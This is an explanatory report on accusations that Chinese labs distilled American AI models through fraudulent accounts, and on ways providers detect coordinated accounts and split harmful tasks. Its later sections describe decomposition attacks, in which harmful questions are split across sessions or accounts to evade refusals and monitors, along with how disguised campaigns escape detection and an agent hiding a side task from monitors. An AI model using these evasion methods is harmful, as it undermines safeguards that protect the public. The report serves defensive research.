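The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference isn't very strong, because the effort a laboratory puts into collecting answers reflects how useful it expected them to be, and the benefit to the finished model could be much smaller. The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. That is a fair objection, though it doesn't establish how much of DeepSeek's data came from distillation.

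Some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, but August is still late for "mid-2025". Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which nobody needs a false account to use because OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download.

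The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, its newest model. Anthropic's September report mentions Fable in only one distillation case, which appears to be Zhipu's failed attempt, and says that Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus models. Both accounts could be right if Moonshot got the Fable data from a reseller or by some other route that Anthropic couldn't see. Without further evidence, it would be unwise to rely on the advisory for which model's data was used to train which other model.

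### How far to trust the accusations

Most of this evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused, or from their government, and the logs aren't public. Anthropic also has a financial interest, since it was preparing to go public when it published the September report, as NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* notes. It also supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and argued in February that the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for those restrictions.

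The sources agree, but they may not be independent. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about attempts to copy their models, according to *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, an article in the Russian news outlet The Insider. The agencies may well have used some of the same information. It would be much better evidence if three companies had each recognised a laboratory separately than if they had shared information first.

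Anthropic is in a good position to know that thousands of accounts acted together, because it has their requests, payments and timing. Identifying the laboratory behind them is harder because the requests pass through relays, and outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of metadata they can't see. A provider normally can't see what happens to the answers afterwards. But Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used it to help build systems for developing models. If that is right, Anthropic had an unusual view of the training itself.

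There is also a little outside evidence. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis of its answers. The Insider reports that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of them. A model trained on Claude's answers could easily learn to do this, so the finding supports the accusation. However, people post Claude's answers all over the web, where any developer might collect them, so the analysis can't show whether Moonshot used false accounts.

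In July, researchers who defended K3 pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report has since supplied account numbers, dates and descriptions of individual cases, but the researchers still can't check these against the underlying records.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond to a request made outside business hours. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six companies in the government's advisory replied immediately. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since companies often avoid commenting on accusations that could lead to sanctions.

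Two companies had answered earlier accusations. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers, in documents accompanying their *Nature* paper, said R1's success didn't depend on training on rivals' output. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told journalists in July that K3's gains came from its original architecture and that it wasn't a distilled copy of an existing model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) gives Huang's explanation in some detail. Neither statement rules out that Claude's answers were used for part of a model's training, and Huang spoke before Anthropic published its claims about forwarded requests.

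### How much does distillation explain?

Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, one of the accusers, has made the same point as Huang. The article by 李 also reports that Ball publicly attacked K3 but conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance. His admission carries more weight than Huang's denial because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite.

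The White House has offered another explanation for K3 alongside distillation. Kratsios said that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used more of these chips in Thailand, probably for training. If he is right, some of the improvement that people attribute to Claude's answers may have come from better hardware.

The answers would be a small part of a model's training data by volume. Huang described an improved training method that gets the value of "40T" out of "20T" of data, presumably trillions of tokens. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would total 23 billion tokens, about 0.1% of 20 trillion, and Alibaba's 151 million would be less than 1%.

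The answers could still have been important. Developers use distillation mainly in post-training, when they teach skills such as coding and following instructions to a model that has already learned from a huge body of general text. A fairly small number of good examples can make a large difference at this stage. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. That would make narrow campaigns more worrying than their subject matter suggests, but Anthropic doesn't describe the experiments, so it is hard to know how widely the result applies.

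Outsiders also have difficulty telling how much a model depends on another model's answers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, gives an example. A developer uses GPT's answers to train a small model that converts PDF files to clean text, runs it over a large collection of documents, and trains a third model, often from scratch, on the result. It is unclear whether the third model is a distillation of GPT. It depends on GPT in some way, but nobody could easily say how much worse it would be without GPT. A laboratory that mixes Claude's answers with human writing, its own models' output and purchased transcripts might not be able to say how much Claude's answers helped, either.

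The American position is also a little awkward. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory that Chinese companies "can never get ahead" because they distil American models. Lambert cites a similar argument from the investor Kevin Xu, that companies addicted to distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. On this view, cutting Chinese companies off from American models would help American laboratories in the short term but might produce stronger competitors later.

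### The charge of double standards

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory as baseless on 9 September. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and said American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models.

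The ministry is right about the technique. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones, and that the Olmo models he works on draw on both open and closed models. But the Chinese models behind Nemotron have published weights, so Nvidia could download and run them without getting around a regional ban or opening accounts under false names.

Elon Musk's company xAI is a closer parallel, because it distilled models from OpenAI, which sells access to its best models without publishing their weights. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in court whether xAI had done this, he answered "Partly" and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Providers' terms usually forbid using an API to build a competing model, but according to Lambert they have rarely enforced this. He knows of only one prominent case of a provider restricting a company's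 accounts before the recent action against Chinese laboratories. The rule does look different when providers apply it to Chinese competitors after seldom applying it to American start-ups.

Critics also object that the accusers built their own models from books, websites and images, mostly without asking the owners. Fortune (2026) covered the February accusations as a dispute over the line between theft and standard industry practice. The objection weakens the claim that using someone else's output without permission is wrong in itself, at least when an AI company makes that claim. It is less effective against the complaint about false identities and stolen payment cards, because using those would be fraud even if nobody used the answers.

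Lambert would separate the two complaints by dropping the phrase "distillation attack". He thinks providers should stop people from getting around their API restrictions, but he would call that jailbreaking or abuse so that distillation, an ordinary technique, doesn't get a bad name. The distinction is also practical, because a provider can't see what a customer does with an answer but has some chance of discovering that one customer is behind 5,000 accounts.

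## How can a provider tell that separate accounts are working together?

A provider can often connect accounts without reading their requests. If forty accounts under different names pay with the same card, the same person or company is probably behind them. Anthropic identified the laboratories in its February disclosure partly from correlated network addresses. When accounts share no such details, the provider has to compare the timing and content of their requests, which is harder and leads to more mistakes.

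### Shared cards, addresses and habits

Most evidence that links accounts can also have an innocent explanation.

| What the accounts share | Why it suggests one operator | How unrelated or honest accounts come to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Someone pays for all of them | A company pays for its staff |
| Network address | The requests come from one machine or building | Offices, universities and VPN services put many people behind one address |
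| Device or software details | One computer or program sends the requests | Thousands of developers use the same software library |
| Sign-up time | Someone opened the accounts in a batch | A course or workshop begins |
| Prompt template | One program writes the requests | People copy a popular prompt from a tutorial |
| Timing of requests | One program hands out the work | Scheduled jobs start on the hour |

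A shared payment card is strong evidence that accounts are working together, because strangers rarely use the same one. A shared prompt template can also be strong evidence if it is long and unusual. Khilar notes that Anthropic linked the accounts in Alibaba's campaign because they all used one fixed prompt. Similar working hours are much weaker evidence, since millions of people keep them.

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends monitoring new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, traffic on the scale of a large company, and the ratio of subscriptions to usage. None of these signs links one account to another, and a legitimate start-up might show all of them, but they help narrow down which accounts to investigate. If 300 accounts hit their limits on the day they opened, it is worth checking who paid for them. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational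 accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that it says people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts.

A careful operator leaves less evidence linking its accounts. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

Accounts can also match by coincidence. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a detail that unrelated accounts share only once in a million pairs would produce 500,000 false matches. Requiring two such details to match would leave fewer than one false match on average if the details were independent. Often they are not independent, because colleagues may share a card, an address and a software library.

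### From pairs to groups

A provider can combine these matches in a graph, a network of points joined by lines. Each point is an account, and a line between two accounts means that they share something, with a heavier line for stronger evidence. The simplest way to form groups is to put accounts together whenever a chain of lines connects them, but then a single account can merge unrelated groups. For example, one student who uses an employer's card and a university's network would join everyone at the company to everyone at the university.

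Dense groups, in which most accounts are directly linked to most of the others, are more reliable evidence of coordination than chains of links. A chain can connect forty accounts with only 39 links, and a single accidental link can attach an unrelated account. Forty accounts form 780 pairs, and if 700 of those pairs share something, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.

Researchers developed methods for finding such groups while studying fraud and fake accounts on social networks. Khilar lists several, including CopyCatch (2013) and Fraudar (2016), which find accounts that act in lockstep. Fraudar starts from a table with a row for each account and a column for each thing that accounts might have in common. It repeatedly removes the row or column that contributes least to the table's density, then keeps the densest block it found. Columns that many accounts share count for less.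 In Khilar's version, the columns are topics, and a topic that *d* accounts ask about has a weight of 1/log(*d* + 5), so a topic shared by 15 accounts counts about three times as much as one shared by 10,000.

EigenSpokes (2010) uses singular vectors to find groups of accounts. Each vector gives every account a weight, and accounts that share many of the same columns get large weights. Other methods, such as SynchroTrap (2014), group accounts by when they act.

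### Accounts that take turns

Accounts in an API campaign may take turns instead of acting at once. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of eight copies of a program sharing 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer, and sends its next request through another account. At most eight accounts are busy at any moment, and when one falls idle, another soon starts. The number of busy accounts would vary much more if 40 unrelated people were using them.

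Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for the separate accounts. The ratio, *R*, is 1 for unrelated accounts, because the variances of independent quantities add up. For *K* copies that are each busy a fraction *p* of the time and choose among *M* accounts at random, with *K* smaller than *M*, it is

*R* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/*M*).

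With *p* = 0.8 and *M* = 40, *R* is about 0.2, so the total varies only a fifth as much as it would for unrelated accounts. The calculation needs only the start and end time of each request.

Khilar tested this and related measures on three hours of traffic from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models for customers. Each hour had 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts, and Khilar added simulated campaigns to them. Khilar gave the method a fifth of the accounts in a simulated group, and it ranked all the other accounts by how well their timing fitted the group's. With 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen outsider 94% to 100% of the time for four kinds of group.

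That score makes detection look more accurate than it is. In a laboratory test with 703 accounts, a method that scored 97% on the same measure produced a list in which only 72% of the top accounts belonged to the group, because outsiders greatly outnumber members. The imbalance would be even greater at a large provider.

Searching without any known accounts worked less well. It missed the planted groups in Khilar's main test but found a real group of 46 accounts, each of which had completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, nearly all to one model. Random assignment would typically have put the counts about 14 away from the average, so a program was almost certainly distributing the requests evenly. A later search found a similar group of 56 accounts. Khilar's software classified both groups as relays, but outsiders don't know who runs them, and sharing accounts this way may be legitimate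 on Chutes.

In Khilar's laboratory test, the software also couldn't distinguish a campaign from an imaginary company that spread its own work over ten accounts. Timing can show that one program is running several accounts, but a provider needs other evidence to determine the program's purpose.

To test a suspected link between accounts, a provider can secretly delay the end of about half its answers, chosen at random, by 150 milliseconds. If a program is waiting for a delayed answer before using a different account, its next request on that account will also tend to come later. Requests from unrelated accounts would match the delays only by chance. Khilar divided several simulated groups in half and found links between the halves that chance would produce at most once in 2,000 tries, the strongest result the test could give. None of the 50 groups of simulated ordinary users showed a link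 that chance would produce as rarely as once in 100 tries. The delay averaged 76 milliseconds per answer, which few people would notice.

All these timing methods depend on how the operator's software behaves, so an attacker who knew about them could escape detection. Khilar found that doing so reduced the campaign's speed by about 40% when the provider allowed few requests per account and the attacker could run few at once. Under looser limits, it had almost no effect on speed.

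### Detectors that judge one account

Early research on model extraction mostly examined each account separately. PRADA (2019) and SEAT (2021) are typical in flagging an account when its queries look unusual. Khilar reports that SEAT forced attackers who adapted to it to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts, which is little protection when accounts are cheap.

These detectors are now mostly obsolete against distributed campaigns. When Khilar gave every campaign account the same number of queries as a typical user, a per-account test caught the campaign at most 1% of the time.

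Another approach ignores accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that compares all the queries in a period with past traffic assumed to be benign, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. In tests on 14 combinations of attack and normal queries, it worked well even when the traffic mixed many users. But the alarm covers the traffic as a whole, so the provider still doesn't know which accounts to investigate. In Khilar's tests, the method also raised false alarms in 11.6% of cases, against a target of 1%, because the subjects people ask about change from month to month.

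### When only the questions are left

When metadata doesn't connect the accounts, a provider can use the query monitor in Khilar's October 2026 preprint. The monitor runs weekly and looks for groups of accounts that seem to be collecting answers for the same party.

It first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two questions about capital gains tax have similar embeddings, and a request for a birthday poem has a very different one.

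The monitor then summarises each account. Imagine a dial with one arrow for each of the account's queries, where the embedding determines which way the arrow points. If the queries are all about one subject, the arrows point in similar directions and add up to a long arrow. If they are about everything under the sun, the arrows largely cancel. One dial can't separate every subject, so Khilar uses 300 with different settings. The total on dial *j* for account *a* is

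*ρ*(*a*, *j*) = sum over the account's queries *x* of exp(−i *ω*ⱼ · *φ*(*x*)),

where *φ*(*x*) is the query's embedding, *ω*ⱼ is the dial's setting, and the exponential is an arrow of length one. Together the 300 totals form a fingerprint of what the account asks about.

Some subjects are always popular, so the monitor compares each fingerprint with traffic from the previous four weeks. For an account with *n* queries, it subtracts *n* times the average contribution of an ordinary query from the fingerprint and divides the result by √*n*. It also rescales the fingerprint's values to allow for how much they normally vary. As a result, an account that asks thirty homework questions doesn't stand out much if many people asked about homework during those four weeks.

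The remainder is the account's deviation from normal traffic, and the monitor looks for accounts that deviate in the same direction. It ignores the size of each deviation, because otherwise one person who asks only about chemistry could dominate the result. Fifty accounts form 1,225 pairs, so even modest similarities add up to a noticeable block. The monitor finds the strongest block by calculating an eigenvector that gives each account a weight, much as EigenSpokes does. It then flags as suspects the smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight.

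The suspected accounts then receive a single score based on their combined queries. The score is high if the queries concentrate on a broad subject but include few near-duplicates. Near-duplicates are common in groups of ordinary users.

Khilar sets the alarm threshold by calculating the same score for whole past weeks and choosing the value that only 1% of those scores exceed. Setting the threshold once, on early weeks, is easier but gave false alarms in 12% of later tests. Building artificial weeks from randomly chosen accounts is also easier, but it fails because it breaks up groups the threshold has to allow for, such as a class doing the same homework.

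### The most coordinated ordinary users

Even in a week without a campaign, some group of accounts will look more suspicious than the rest. The alarm threshold is therefore set so high that the most coordinated group of ordinary users would exceed it in only 1% of weeks. A campaign has to exceed the same threshold to be detected, a limit Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier.

In one set of tests with 250 accounts and no campaign, the median score of the top group was 1.27, but the highest 1% of scores were above 3.28. A campaign that scored 2.5 would look far more coordinated than the typical top group of ordinary users but still wouldn't set off the alarm.

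Better software can't always distinguish a coordinated campaign from honest use. Suppose that in a fraction *π* of weeks, a group of honest users sends queries that are statistically the same as the campaign's. A test that raises false alarms in at most a fraction *α* of weeks can then catch the campaign in at most a fraction *α*/*π* of the weeks it runs. If such a group appears in one week in five and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, it will catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. To do better, the provider would need evidence other than the queries.

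The amount of coordination among ordinary users also changes over time. Khilar measured it by comparing real weeks of traffic with artificial ones made by shuffling queries among accounts. The strongest pattern was 1.14 times as strong in real traffic as in shuffled traffic during the weeks used to develop the monitor, and 2.22 times as strong in later weeks from the same service. A provider therefore has to keep measuring its own traffic, and results from one service may be a poor guide to another.

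### How long detection takes

If a campaign is too weak to trigger an alarm in a single week, the provider can add up evidence over several. Each week's score is somewhat more likely, or less likely, if there is a campaign than if there isn't. The provider takes the logarithm of that likelihood ratio each week and keeps a running total. On average a campaign adds an amount *D*, known as the relative entropy, which measures how much its weekly scores differ from those of ordinary traffic. The best possible test needs an average of about

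ln(1/*α*) / *D* weeks,

where *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For *α* = 0.01, the total has to reach ln(100), or about 4.6. If *D* = 0.5, that takes 4.6/0.5, or about nine weeks. Halving *D* doubles the wait to about 18 weeks, while a campaign with *D* = 0 never accumulates any evidence.

The formula assumes that weeks are independent, that the campaign continues throughout, and that the provider knows how its scores are distributed. A real provider doesn't know this distribution, so Khilar's practical version measures how unusual each score is compared with past weeks. Each week can add at most 2.24 to the total, so even an obvious campaign needs at least three weeks to reach 4.6.

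A campaign keeps collecting answers while the provider waits. Khilar's simulated campaigns sent about 1,640 queries a week, which would yield nearly 15,000 answers in nine weeks. The provider could act on weekly alarms instead, but the chance of a false alarm grows over time. At a false-alarm rate of 2% a week, the chance of at least one in 16 weeks is about 28%, close to the quarter that Khilar observed.

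### What the monitor caught

Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised network address as an account. Khilar developed the monitor on data from April 2023 to April 2024, then fixed every setting and ran it once on 17 later weeks that were not used in the design. This matters because a researcher who keeps adjusting a detector to the same data will eventually make it look good.

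The planted campaigns used 50 accounts and sent problems from a public maths dataset. A detection counted only if the alarm went off with the campaign present and did not go off for the same traffic without it. The table compares the monitor described above with an earlier version that also used the size of each account's deviation, and with a version that scored up to 20 groups instead of one.

| Share of weekly tests with an alarm | Direction only | Direction and size | Up to 20 groups |
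|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Plain campaign | 100% | 86% | 97% |
| Disguised campaign | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Best-disguised campaign | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest benchmark run, ten accounts | 100% | 87% | 97% |
| Honest benchmark run, three accounts | 34% | 88% | 93% |

The plain campaign was easy to catch, although each account sent only about 33 queries a week. The false alarm rate was about twice the 1% Khilar had aimed for. Comparing directions clearly helped catch disguised campaigns. The detection rate ranged from 50% to 57% over repeated runs and rose to 89% with a different embedding model.

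The benchmark results show that an alarm from Khilar's monitor is not proof of distillation. A customer who tests a model on a standard set of maths questions from ten accounts triggers the alarm as often as a distiller does. In earlier tests, the monitor caught campaigns with human-written questions 94% of the time, compared with 79% for generated questions. It detects groups of accounts that concentrate on a subject ordinary users seldom ask about, whether or not they are distilling a model.

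A disguise can also make the answers less useful. Khilar trained a student model on each campaign's questions and answers. The campaigns that evaded every detector improved its maths at most 42% as much as the plain one did. But this student had only 360 million parameters and could barely do school maths beforehand. A stronger student needed only about 100 examples and learned as much from disguised campaigns as from plain ones. An established laboratory's model would probably be more like the stronger student.

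The monitor also detects less when campaign traffic is already in the past weeks used to set its threshold, because it treats some of that traffic as normal. In one such test, the direction-only version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the version with up to 20 groups caught nothing. Khilar recommends keeping an older, frozen set of weeks for comparison, although this restored only part of the lost detection in the earlier tests.

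### A few accounts among thousands

The high detection rates come from tests in which the campaign controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts. On a service with 100,000 accounts, the same 50 accounts would make up 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the campaign's share to 2.5% or less, no version had both a useful detection rate and an acceptable number of false alarms.

When Khilar gave the scoring step the correct list of 50 accounts, they scored above the threshold even in a population of 10,000. The monitor failed because it picked other groups first. Checking up to 20 groups solved this for plain campaigns, but only with a threshold set from the same traffic that Khilar was testing, which a provider can't do. The best realistic threshold produced false alarms 5% of the time.

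Real campaigns can be much larger than 50 accounts. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 would be about 0.5% of a service with a million accounts. That is the same share as 50 among 10,000, but the larger group might be easier to find because more accounts would be acting alike. Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts in these tests, so they don't show whether larger campaigns are easier to find.

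Another reason for caution is that the preprint is the work of one independent researcher. WildChat also contains consumer chats, whereas distillers often use APIs, where automated requests and templates are probably more common. Network addresses are poor substitutes for accounts too, since an office may share one and a traveller may use several. Khilar openly reports that 74 of the 184 predictions written down before the experiments were wrong.

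Query monitoring looks much more useful when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and added the 50 others whose queries deviated in the most similar direction. This recovered 96–100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. The test conditions were favourable, because Khilar used an idealised threshold and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. With 15 of the campaign's 50 accounts already known, only 35 were left to find, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts must have been innocent.

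The provider could find the known accounts through a shared card or a filter that recognises suspicious prompts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic claims a false positive rate below 0.1% for its own distillation safeguards, but not whether the rate is per request or per account. One false alarm about an employee of a legitimate company could lead the provider to all of that employee's colleagues. In the timing experiments, the legitimate company's accounts were the easiest to find from a few known members, and the method ranked them perfectly.

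### Why relays are the hard case

A distiller without customers has to find or write its own questions, and Khilar's simulated attackers struggled to find enough that were both useful for training and typical of ordinary users. A relay doesn't have this problem because real people supply the questions. If the requests from its accounts have the same statistical pattern as everyone else's, the *α*/*π* limit applies and no monitor that relies on queries alone can identify those accounts.

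Relayed traffic may not match ordinary traffic that closely. An account that carries a dozen people's requests might switch from a tax return to a wedding speech to a software bug within a minute, which would be odd for one person. A relay might also forward only the most valuable requests. A monitor might be able to detect either pattern, but Khilar didn't simulate relays in the query study and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

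Timing can help link accounts when their questions don't, as the evenly loaded groups on Chutes suggest. It works best when a relay assigns requests to accounts in a regular order. In Khilar's laboratory tests, a relay that assigned requests less predictably mostly looked like a set of unrelated users. Metadata then becomes important again, because the relay still has to open and pay for its accounts.

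Even a correctly identified relay may keep none of the model's answers, and so not be distilling anything. It may be reselling access to people the provider would refuse to serve, or saving developers from managing several subscriptions.

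## Can a monitor catch a harmful task split across accounts?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into computer networks. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's software split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking that a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The software kept track of the whole attack and combined results from different sessions, while people made only the main decisions.

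The amount of activity gave the first warning. At its peak the campaign sent several requests a second, far faster than people could have typed them, and Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. At that point Anthropic knew only that the activity was suspicious. Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. Brown and colleagues describe this work as "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions". Anthropic's report doesn't describe it that way or give the number of accounts, but it is hard to see how else investigators could have recognised an espionage campaign when each task looked legitimate.

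A group that worked more slowly might never have triggered the first alarm. To catch it, a provider would need a monitor that can connect the pieces of a decomposition attack even when there is no burst of traffic.

### Remembering one customer's requests

A split task is easiest to catch when one customer asks for all the pieces from the same account, perhaps in different conversations. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps a provider to remember each customer's earlier requests.

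They first needed questions that would give an attacker a reason to split a task. A capable model had to refuse each question, and a weaker model without safeguards had to get it wrong. Several capable models also had to agree on the answer. Of the 4,800 questions they generated, 50 about biology met all these conditions, along with some about cybersecurity.

They then measured what the attacker gains from the capable model, which they call misuse uplift:

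uplift = (share of questions answered correctly with its help) − (share the weaker model answers correctly alone).

The weaker model did little better than guessing. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when the attacker asked them directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting the questions raised the figure to 50.6%, while the best jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse, reached 18.7%. Splitting had no such advantage against Gemini 2.5 Pro, since jailbreaks already produced correct answers to 89% of the questions. Both models are now well behind the best available, but attackers probably still gain more from splitting a task when the model is better at refusing the whole task.

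Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had trouble recognising the pieces one at a time. It scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one 60% of the time for split tasks and 71% of the time for jailbreaks, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 76% and 89%. The test was demanding because the harmless prompts were also pieces of technical questions, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart by subject alone.

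The stateful monitor in this study keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and gives them to a language model to read together. With the trained Llama Guard, this memory raised the chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one only from 76% to 79%. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it raised the chance from 71% to 86%. Memory seems to be much more useful when the model is good at working out what the prompts have in common.

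Having the monitor remember the most suspicious prompts, rather than the latest ones, keeps harmless requests from eventually pushing out earlier evidence. Even so, every classifier's false positive rate rose considerably when harmless requests greatly outnumbered harmful ones.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a related finding by Hills and colleagues, in which an AI agent spread a hidden side task across several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were just given more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it.

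*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a monitor that keeps a list of what each user has obtained instead of storing prompts. In tests of nine models on two harmful tasks, attackers obtained at least half of what they needed in 18.7% of attempts when they put the whole task in one prompt, 26% when they spread it over one conversation, and 37.4% when they used a separate session for each piece. Some models, including GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

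Magnet starts from a list of components that experts consider necessary for various attacks. Whenever a session produces one of these components, Magnet permanently records it for that user. It flags the user once the record contains a chosen fraction of the components for any one attack. Harmless sessions don't change that fraction, so they can't dilute the evidence. The user's stated purpose doesn't change it either, which is useful because a false explanation is easy to write.

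Both designs need to know which requests come from the same user. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker stays on one account and leave other cases to future work. If an attacker spreads eight components of a task over eight accounts, Magnet has eight lists, each with only one component ticked.

### Grouping conversations by content

The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues, whose lead author also led the 2025 study, groups conversations by content, whichever account they come from. It processes each new request as follows:

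1. A language model reads the current conversation and scores how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1. On its own, this would be an ordinary per-request filter.
2. The monitor turns the conversation into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that Khilar's query monitor uses.
3. It compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the conversation joins that cluster and the centre moves slightly towards it. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
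4. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without duplicates, so that weak signals from different accounts can add up.
5. If the current conversation has a high score, or the cluster has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the conversation together with the most suspicious earlier ones from the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request.

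A cluster qualifies for review when its highest scores add up to more than a threshold and enough of those scores exceed a minimum. For example, suppose a filter refuses anything that scores above 0.8, and a cluster goes to review when its five highest scores total more than 2. Five conversations from five accounts, each scoring 0.45, would all pass the filter, but their scores total 2.25, so the next related request would go to the language model for review.

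The monitor has to work while customers wait, so it compares each request with cluster centres instead of with every earlier conversation. If 100,000 conversations form 500 clusters, it makes 500 comparisons instead of 100,000. For about 99% of traffic, the monitor only scores the request and finds its cluster, which adds negligible delay. The remaining requests have to wait for a language model to read the collected evidence.

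This approach depends on the pieces of an attack being similar in some way. Brown and colleagues found that pieces often keep subtle features of their shared target, even when each one is disguised. But the pieces of some tasks have very little in common. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary embedding may place the battery question near other battery questions and far from the motor question.

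Liao and colleagues therefore trained an embedding model to group questions that serve the same purpose. It has only 22 million parameters, but it was better at finding related questions than much larger general-purpose embedding models, including for purposes that weren't in its training data. A provider could use such a model to gather related requests before running a classifier on them.

Their results also suggest that partial refusals are not a reliable defence. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the pieces in their tests, more than any other model. But when the attacker's software combined what GPT-5.2 provided, the output was competitive with that from the other models.

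### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested their monitor on tasks from security competitions, in which participants break into a practice system or take apart a program to find hidden text. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten hard tasks by itself, but up to 40% when it could delegate parts of them to GPT-5.2 agents. A per-request filter caught nearly every attack that stayed in one conversation, but only about 20% of these split attacks at the same false positive rate.

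For the main experiment, the researchers inserted 50 split attacks at random points in benign traffic from coding agents and web tasks. They used either 10 or 100 benign conversations for every attack conversation, and ran everything five times with different benign traffic. One example at the 100-to-1 ratio had 272 attack conversations among 27,200 benign ones. The stateful monitor and the per-request filter both used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, so a better judge can't explain the difference between them.

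| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Safeguard | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful monitor | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Per-request filter | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful monitor | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Per-request filter | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful monitor, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Per-request filter, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

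The stateful monitor was better in every comparison. In the last comparison, it caught the same share of campaigns as the filter and interrupted fewer than half as many benign conversations.

However, these false positive rates would be a serious problem on a large service. With a million benign conversations a day, a rate of 4.30% means refusing something in 43,000 of them. The more lenient setting would reduce that to 14,700, but a third of the campaigns would get through without a single refusal. The figures for campaigns caught also slightly overstate the monitor's success, since a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. An attacker who is refused once may still have learned a good deal from the other requests.

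According to Brown and colleagues, the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly because the settings have different false positive rates. The monitor led the filter by 6 to 12 percentage points in the lighter traffic and by about 11 in the heavier. The increase in interrupted benign conversations is clearer. Catching about 85% of campaigns meant interrupting at most about 3% of them in the lighter traffic, compared with 4.3% in the heavier.

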